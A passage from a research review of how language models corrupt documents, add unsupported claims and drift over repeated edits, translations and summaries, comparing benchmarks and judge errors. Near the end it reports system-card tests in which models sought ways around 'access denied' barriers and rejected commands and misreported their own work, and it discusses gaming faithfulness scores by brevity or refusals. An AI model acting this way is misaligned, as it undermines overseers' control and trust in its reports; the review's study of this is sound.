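The kind of document also matters. On Python files, 17 of the 19 models scored at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that score for only 11 of the 52 kinds of document. In a separate analysis of single round trips by GPT-5.2, documents with more natural prose lost more, while those with repetitive structures lost less. This suggests that essays and reports may fare worse, although the tasks were not ordinary prose editing.

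### Why the losses slow down

GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% of the score in the first round trip. If it had kept the same proportion in each of the ten, it would have finished with 0.943^10, or about 56%. It finished with 71.5%, so its average loss per round trip was smaller after the first.

This could happen without any single document becoming safer to edit. Suppose half the documents lose nothing in any round trip, and the other half lose 11.4% of their remaining score each time. The average after one round trip is 94.3, the same as GPT-5.4's. After ten it is about 65, even though no document's percentage loss per trip has changed. The average falls more slowly over time because the fragile documents have less score left to lose.

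Repeated instructions probably contribute too. Laban and colleagues ran a version in which the model performed the same round trip ten times. GPT-5.4's score fell only from 94.0 to 87.1 in the paper's table, or 88.5 in its text. With a mixture of tasks on the same documents, it fell to 66.9. A model may make most of its errors the first time it does a task, then reproduce the result fairly consistently. Ten different tasks might therefore do more damage than the main experiment shows.

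*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found a similar pattern when models repeatedly revised their own text. The distance between successive versions shrank roughly exponentially as the text approached a form that the model mostly left unchanged. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) had models repeatedly paraphrase or translate sentences, and found that the results could keep changing or fall into a cycle. A text that has stopped changing isn't necessarily faithful to the original, because the model may already have made all the changes it tends to make. For example, once an edit has changed "suggests" to "has shown", later edits may leave the stronger claim in place.

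The damage continued in longer tests. GPT-5.4's score fell from 79.7 after 10 edits to 66.2 after 50 and 58.7 after 100, even though the extra edits only repeated earlier tasks.

### A few large failures

Most individual documents deteriorated in jumps, although the average scores fell steadily. Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever a document's score dropped by at least ten points in one round trip. These failures accounted for about 81% of GPT-5.4's total damage and 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. In other round trips, the models often reproduced the document almost perfectly.

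By the end of 20 edits, 55.2% of GPT-5.4's runs and 38.1% of Gemini's had at least one critical failure. For GPT-5.4, 13.9% of runs had one in the first round trip. If every later round trip carried the same independent risk, about 78% of runs would have had one by the end. The lower actual figure is consistent with some documents being much more prone to failure than others, though the repeated tasks may also have reduced the risk.

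A user who finds the first few edits accurate has limited reason to trust the next one. The stronger models had critical failures later and in fewer runs, but when their documents deteriorated, large failures still accounted for most of the loss.

### Where an invented entry would be counted

Laban and colleagues separated the damage into deletion and corruption by counting items, such as ledger entries or ingredients, before and after editing:

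coverage = min(items after / items before, 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − score

Suppose a ledger starts with 100 entries, ends with 95, and scores 0.80. Its coverage is 0.95, so deletion accounts for 0.05 of the 0.20 loss and corruption for the other 0.15.

If the model drops five real entries and invents five others, the ledger still has 100 entries, so coverage is 1 and the formula attributes all the damage to corruption. If the model keeps every real entry and adds five invented ones, coverage is still 1 because the formula caps it there. The additions then count as damage only if the comparison program lowers the score for them. "Corruption" in this analysis can therefore include unsupported additions, not just content that is still present but wrong.

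On the 38 kinds of document where such counts made sense, deletion caused 70% to 73% of the damage by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger models mostly kept the right number of items but introduced errors into them. These errors are harder to notice than a shortened document.

A second analysis sorted individual failures into 11 categories. One was hallucination, but the published totals combine it with eight others, including arithmetic errors, duplicated content and changes in order. The appendices give no example of an invented entry. The benchmark therefore shows that documents deteriorate, but not how often models add unsupported claims.

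### Longer documents

Laban and colleagues tested the effect of document length by giving GPT-5.4 shorter and longer versions of five documents: a ledger, a calendar, a playlist, a satellite list and a spreadsheet. They gave the same instructions for every version of a document and included no irrelevant files in the prompts.

| Length of document | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
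| 4,000 tokens | 94.1 | 79.0 |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

In this test, the proportion of correct ledger entries fell as documents got longer, so the model handled each entry less reliably. If each entry had the same chance of going wrong regardless of document length, doubling the number of entries would double the errors but leave that proportion unchanged.

With only five documents at each length, the individual scores are uncertain. For example, the 6,000-token versions scored higher than the 1,000-token versions after two edits. But after 20 edits, the overall decline with length was large.

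### Tools that rewrite the whole file

A model with access to tools could in principle avoid retyping a document. It could write a short program that moves each ledger entry into the right file, leaving the amounts untouched. Laban and colleagues let four models read, write and delete files and run Python code. In a separate test, they removed the irrelevant files from the prompt. The table gives the scores after 20 edits:

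| Model | Main experiment | With tools | Without irrelevant files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 52.3 |

All four models did worse with tools, by about six points on average. One reason may be that they often still wrote files directly, as they had without tools. GPT-4.1 did this in 75% of cases and used code alone in only 10%. GPT-5.4 wrote files directly in 49% of cases and used code alone in 45%. The models also processed two to five times as much input when using tools, which may have made errors more likely.

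The programmer Simon Willison criticised this test in the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. He pointed out that reading a file and writing it all back is the same risky process with an extra step. Modern coding agents have commands that replace or insert a specific passage, but the test didn't provide them. The prompt allowed the models to do the same thing by writing Python code, but didn't encourage it.

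This is a serious limitation, because the experiment provides little evidence of how well patches protect a document over many rounds. Even with those commands, some of the tasks would be difficult. Splitting a ledger by category affects every entry, and the model still has to decide where each one belongs. Code can also cause damage. Another commenter in the Hacker News thread described a model that was asked to update the comments at the top of some source files and wrote a program that also changed every line ending.

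Microsoft, which employs Laban and colleagues, published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* in response to the wider discussion. It describes the benchmark as a stress test, not a measure of overall ability, and warns that the simple set of tools doesn't represent commercial systems. It says such systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools, but gives no scores for them. The best test of this claim would be to run the same 20 edits with a search-and-replace tool and a check after each step.

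Newer models may also do considerably better than those tested. The GPT-5.4 version in the test dates from March 2026, 16 months after the GPT-4o version, and scored 57 points higher. *WordEval* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests eight systems that edit documents in Microsoft Word. Many of them struggled even with single edits, and the strongest scored lower when a task combined several. The benchmark doesn't repeat the ledger experiment, its documents are artificial, and the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

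### Irrelevant files in the prompt

In the main experiment, every prompt also contained distractor documents, files on a related subject that aren't needed for the edit. For the Hack Club ledger, these included a list of the organisation's accounts and its policy on reimbursing expenses. Each set was 8,000 to 12,000 tokens long, usually longer than the document being edited.

Removing the irrelevant documents raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20. The other three models also finished 2.8 to 8.4 points higher. The paper reports an improvement for every model at every stage, but in its table GPT-4.1 scored 0.8 points lower without the irrelevant documents after two edits. The early differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the later ones are all improvements.

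Part of this growth is expected, because small differences in loss add up over repeated edits. If all ten round trips had matched GPT-5.4's first, the gap between documents edited with and without distractors would have been about 2.4 points. The actual gap was more than twice as large, so measuring only the first round trip would understate the harm from distractors.

The experiment doesn't show how the distractors affected the model's edits. The model might have made unsupported additions by copying details that didn't belong in the ledger, or it might have lost track of some entries because the prompt was longer. The researchers chose files that shouldn't affect the task, unlike the job advertisements in the résumé experiments, which encouraged models to borrow skills. Removing the files also made the prompts much shorter, so replacing them with unrelated text of the same length would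 show whether their subject mattered.

In the tool experiment, the four models initially saw only the names of the distractor files and could choose which to open. They opened between 7% and 22% of these files, yet scored lower than in the main experiment. Avoiding most of the irrelevant text didn't make up for the other problems with the tools.

### A lorry driver becomes a car

Errors in ordinary prose can build on one another when models translate it repeatedly. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small open-weight models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. The texts were 100 to 200 words long and came from news articles, book summaries and film scripts.

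In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. Llama 3.1 8B translated it into Thai and back:

| Round | What the story reported |
|---|---|
| 2 | The driver was fined after a stone slab damaged a car worth up to £50,000 |
| 10 | A bus received a $50,000 fine after a rock fell from it |
| 50 | A bus received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion |
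| 100 | A small car received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion |

By the tenth round, the car's value had become the amount of the fine, and pounds had become dollars. By the fiftieth, the vehicle that caused the accident had become its victim, so the fine had become compensation. The explosion is an unsupported addition, and it was still there 50 rounds later. By then, a faithful translator would have had to keep it because it was in the text being translated.

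Mohamed and colleagues split each new version into single claims and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them against the original. Comparing round 100 only with round 99 might reveal few errors. Their measure counts unsupported additions and corruption together, and largely misses deletions.

On news articles, Llama lost accuracy more than four times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. When two models shared the work at random and each round passed through both languages, only about 6% of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds. The models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates may not hold for current systems.

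The effect also occurs without translation. When the models were told to rephrase 30 news articles in English while preserving all the original meaning, accuracy declined steadily and hadn't clearly leveled off after 100 rounds.

Two studies of shorter chains suggest which details are vulnerable. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) had two models rewrite texts five times and used a judge model to compare the rewrites' certainty with the original's. In every condition, later versions moved further towards being too certain. Among clinical texts, versions that had become too certain tended to stay that way, while those that had become too cautious were more likely to switch. A rewrite can easily drop a cautious word such as "may", and the next prompt then contains no sign that the writer used it.

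*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) also used five rounds, then trained separate models on the rephrased notes. These models predicted whether a patient would return to hospital about as accurately as before, but they assigned diagnosis codes progressively less accurately. The rephrasing had preserved the broader picture but removed details that the codes depended on. A reader who checks only a report's general impression could miss this loss.

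### Lower temperature and stricter prompts

Mohamed and colleagues tested two ways of slowing the damage, each with Llama on 30 news articles. The first was lowering the temperature. When the model translated between English and French at a temperature close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. At a temperature of 1, accuracy kept falling throughout.

The text stays stable at temperatures near zero because there is so little randomness that once a round returns it unchanged, later rounds will almost always do the same. At higher temperatures, each round can change the text again. In one article, UEFA, the governing body of European football, had fined two national associations because crowds booed the anthems. After 100 rounds, the version written at a temperature near zero still included this. In the version written at 0.75, the anthems themselves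 had been judged offensive, and the version written at 1 no longer mentioned them.

A low temperature doesn't prevent the model from making an error in the first round and then preserving it. It also wouldn't guarantee stability in the ledger experiment, where the instruction changes from one round trip to the next.

The second test compared three prompts:

- **Simple:** translate the text.
- **Base:** translate it while preserving all the original meaning and context.
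- **Constrained:** do the same, with a list of further rules that included "Do not add, omit, or modify any details from the original paragraph."

Stricter prompts kept the text more accurate. The lorry story came from the main experiment, where the base prompt's preservation instruction did not prevent the explosion. The constrained prompt, one of the few in this research that explicitly prohibit additions over many rounds, reduced the damage but did not stop it.

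The prohibition alone may not explain the improvement, because the constrained prompt also included rules about tone and style and put more emphasis on preserving meaning. The accuracy measure also doesn't distinguish additions from altered facts. A cleaner test would add only "do not add any details" to the base prompt, then count how many new claims appear in each round and how many remain in the final text.

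## How current models compare

No model did best in every experiment described so far. Claude Opus 4.7 made some of the smallest code repairs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved documents best over 20 edits. A brief search found no published test that compares unsupported additions directly by giving several current models the same documents, forbidding new facts and counting the violations. Among studies of the newest models, Liao and colleagues' revision experiment comes closest. Its prompts forbade new results and citations, but the researchers counted added doubts, which the prompts didn't forbid.

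Two larger comparisons measure a related behavior, whether a model stays within a supplied document when it summarizes it or answers questions about it. Google runs one, and the other is run by Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations.

### Two tests with a supplied document

Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding with 1,719 examples. Each combines a document of up to 32,000 tokens with a user's request and an instruction to use only the information in the prompt. The requests are for answers, summaries or rewritten documents, mostly on business subjects such as finance and law. In this first version, three language models judged each response as a whole, and one unsupported claim was enough to fail it.

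A year later, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the same prompts, replaced the three judges with two newer ones and made the test part of a larger suite. The other three parts cover questions about images, questions that need a web search, and questions that the model must answer from memory. The table compares ten of their 15 models:

| Model | Passed FACTS Grounding | Correct from memory |
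|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 61.8% | 29.0% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 51.5% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

The margins of error for Grounding are two to three points, so the models in second, third and fourth place are effectively tied. Better recall of facts doesn't make a model more faithful to a document. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered far fewer questions from memory than o3 but passed Grounding almost twice as often. The suite's overall score, an average of all four parts, is therefore a poor guide to faithfulness. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average but came fourth in Grounding.

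In March 2026, GPT-5.2 led FACTS Grounding with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter about benchmarks. OpenAI's scores dropped by almost 20 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then rose by 26 points with GPT-5.2. A new version of a model may therefore behave differently from the old one, and all the models in the table now have successors.

Rewriting a document is the closest of the three tasks to editing, but the published scores combine it with the other two.

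Vectara's test covers only summaries. The current version, launched in late 2025, uses more than 7,700 articles on subjects from sport to medicine, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The prompt limits each summary to 20% of the article's length and includes the instruction "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

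At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were generally higher for longer articles and for difficult ones, such as a technical manual for a processor. If the detector is roughly right, several leading models broke the prohibition in at least one summary in ten. The rates may include corruption as well as additions.

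Vectara has a commercial interest in the results, and its launch post ends by recommending its own detection and correction products. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* of April 2025, an earlier version, ranked the company's Mockingbird-2-Echo model fourth, with a rate of 0.9% measured by the company's own detector. This interest makes independent checks more important, but it doesn't show that the figures are wrong.

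### How often the judges are wrong

Cheng and colleagues compared their two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published accuracy figures imply these counts:

| Judge | Faithful responses it passed (of 252) | Unfaithful responses it passed (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 22 |

Gemini missed about half of the responses that contained unsupported claims. GPT-5 missed fewer but wrongly failed more than a quarter of the faithful responses. A judge that passed every response would have caught no errors but still agreed with the human ratings 79% of the time, more often than either model.

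These errors affect the scores a model can get. On average, the two judges passed 78% of the faithful responses. If they did the same on the whole benchmark, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score about 78%, less than two points above GPT-5.2. A model that made an unsupported claim in every response would still score about 42%.

The real scores don't fit this calculation perfectly, because o3 scored below 42%. Either the judges' error rates vary between models, or the judges disqualified many of o3's responses for not addressing the request. Cheng and colleagues think the scores across their suite show considerable room for progress, but judge error may account for some of the apparent room in Grounding.

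The judges could also overrate models from their own companies. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that models rate their own outputs too highly, and they use two judges to reduce this bias. But the judges come from Google and OpenAI, as do the four highest-scoring models in the table. The first version of the test also had a Claude model as a judge. This bias can't fully explain the scores, since GPT-5.1 and o3 did badly despite having a judge from the same company.

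Vectara's results also depend heavily on the method. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, the company's own paper, cites the limitations of existing detectors as the reason for developing FaithJudge, the judge that learns from examples annotated by people. The next table compares rates from the April 2025 leaderboard with those in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025):

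| Model | Rate with HHEM | Rate with FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 0.8% | 12.52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 6.65% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 1.2% | 11.94% |

With HHEM, the three models had almost equal rates. With FaithJudge, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was little more than half that of the other two. The change of judge doesn't explain the whole difference, because *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* also included question answering and descriptions of data in the FaithJudge tests, and the Gemini versions may differ slightly. Still, a rate below 1% on one leaderboard didn't guarantee a low rate on another. Vectara's newer leaderboard uses HHEM again.

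### Whether the rankings agree

The rankings agree on a few points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash did much better than GPT-4.1 on both FACTS Grounding and FaithJudge. FACTS Grounding and Vectara's newer leaderboard both placed Gemini 3 Pro behind an older Gemini model, so the most capable model in a family isn't necessarily the most faithful.

Other results are harder to reconcile. GPT-5 was among the best models in FACTS Grounding, but its summaries had a hallucination rate above 10% on Vectara's leaderboard. Two versions of GPT-5 took the first two places in HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, with the Claude 4 Opus series close behind. But that ranking combines errors about real-world facts with failures to follow the user's instructions or the supplied text, including omissions and formatting errors.

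The tests also cover different models. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM were among the best performers on Vectara's newer leaderboard, but none of them appear in the results of Cheng and colleagues. The two rankings share so few models that a correlation between them would mean little. A more useful comparison would run the same models on both sets of documents and have people check a sample of the responses from each.

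### Whether reasoning helps

Vectara noted that models that reason before answering, such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, had high error rates. A model that reasons about an article may draw conclusions that the article doesn't state, then include them in the summary. But these models also differ from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in size and training, so the leaderboard doesn't show that reasoning caused the errors.

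In FACTS Grounding, reasoning models appear at both ends of the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are near the top, and o3 is at the bottom, below GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering. FaithJudge's results are also mixed. A May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had a lower rate than GPT-4.1 (9.78% against 11.94%), while o3-mini's rate was slightly higher than GPT-4.1's.

HKU Business School came closer to comparing the same model with and without reasoning. It ranked GPT-5 first in "Thinking" mode and second in "Auto" mode, which automatically adjusts how much the model reasons. This suggests that reasoning helped, but the overall ranking includes questions about the world, where reasoning may help for other reasons. The code repair and Taboo experiments did compare the same models with and without reasoning, and their results were also mixed. Users with access to both modes could try each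 on a few of their own documents.

### Scoring well by saying little

A model can avoid unsupported claims by making few claims. Suppose each claim in a summary has a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. A summary with 10 claims has about a 10% chance of containing an unsupported one, and a summary with 30 claims has about a 26% chance. The shorter summary looks more faithful even though its individual claims are no more reliable.

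Cheng and colleagues try to prevent this by having the judges disqualify responses that don't adequately address the request. In one of their examples, a summary of a report on wind energy describes wind energy as "renewable and clean, but it has some challenges too." Every word may be faithful to the report, but the summary leaves out the advantages and disadvantages the user asked for. The check removes the most evasive responses, but an adequate short response still has fewer chances to fail than a detailed one.

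Vectara calculates its rate only from the articles that a model agrees to summarize, so a model could improve its rate by refusing the difficult ones. To make this visible, Vectara publishes each model's answer rate and average summary length. Its chart of the 25 best models at launch included only those that answered at least 95% of the time. But the published method does not check whether a summary covers the article's main points.

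HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, gives credit for covering useful points, so longer answers tend to score higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) corrects for this by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, and the correction reduced its score from 57.2 to 51.8. Faithfulness tests tend to favor shorter answers, so they could use the opposite correction or report unsupported claims per 1,000 words.

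The loophole is even easier to exploit in editing, because a model could get a perfect score by returning the source document unchanged. A fair test would also have to measure whether the text improved.

### The developers' own measurements

When companies release a new model, they publish a system card that describes its safety tests. The developers report their own figures, and outsiders can seldom reproduce them because the test data are usually private.

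To measure hallucinations in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had reported for factual errors. It counted how often new responses contained any error and how often they repeated the reported error. According to OpenAI, Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the lowest reasoning settings. Because the conversations were unusually difficult, the error rates should be higher than in ordinary use.

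This test measures truth about the world rather than faithfulness to a document, so it can't settle which model makes fewer unsupported additions.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, then changed them to 2% and 9.4% within about three hours. Sol's rate went from about three times Astra's to almost five times. OpenAI attributed the changes to fixes meant to give its best estimate of the models' performance, but later changed the hallucination figure again. Astra had the lower rate in both sets of figures, so the improvement itself is more certain than its size.

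The card also covers explicit restrictions, though these limit what a model does rather than what it writes. In one test, a model met a barrier such as an "access denied" message during an office task. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another test, a second model rejected a command and told the model being tested not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs, and Astra did so in none. Respecting a blocked command is easier to define than adding no new claims, because the rejection specifies exactly which action is off limits. OpenAI warns that a test without failures doesn't prove that a model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

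Two results are more relevant when a user asks the model whether a correction worked. In coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, Sol made misleading statements about its own work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra. A model that reports its work more honestly may also be more reliable when it says it has removed an addition, but OpenAI didn't test this with edited documents.

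Anthropic reports that in a "surprising number of cases", Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Opus 5 is the predecessor of Opus 5.5, which Liao and colleagues tested. The reported cases concern Opus 5's own answers, but the same overconfidence could change a writer's "may" to "does" in an edited document.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic measured factual hallucinations separately from what it calls input hallucinations. Input hallucinations appear to concern the material given to the model, so they are probably closer to unsupported additions. Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty, but this comparison doesn't show how Claude models rank against other companies' models.

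### When a small difference doesn't matter

The earlier calculation for 20 sentences also applies to 20 paragraphs. If a model has an independent 2% chance of making an unsupported addition in each paragraph, the chance of at least one in the document is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. For a model with a 1.5% chance per paragraph, it is about 26%.

The second model is better, but the user still has to check all 20 paragraphs, because the rates can't be used to tell which paragraphs might contain additions. The user would also have trouble telling the models apart, since a test with a good chance of detecting the difference would need about 11,000 edited paragraphs from each. A model would have to make additions in fewer than about one paragraph in 390 to bring the risk for the whole document below 5%.

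Additions are unlikely to be completely independent. They may cluster in documents with gaps a model might fill, such as an empty heading in a template or a skill that a job advertisement asks for and the candidate lacks. At a rate of 2%, an average of 0.4 paragraphs per document would contain an addition whether or not they cluster. If they do cluster, fewer than a third of the documents would be affected, but those would tend to have several additions each.

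Larger differences between models can matter, particularly for someone who processes many documents. If Vectara's rates held for an office's own reports, Gemini 3 Pro would produce about 14 faulty summaries in every 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about three. Using Flash-Lite would save much of the correction work, but someone would still need to read all 100 summaries to find the faulty ones.
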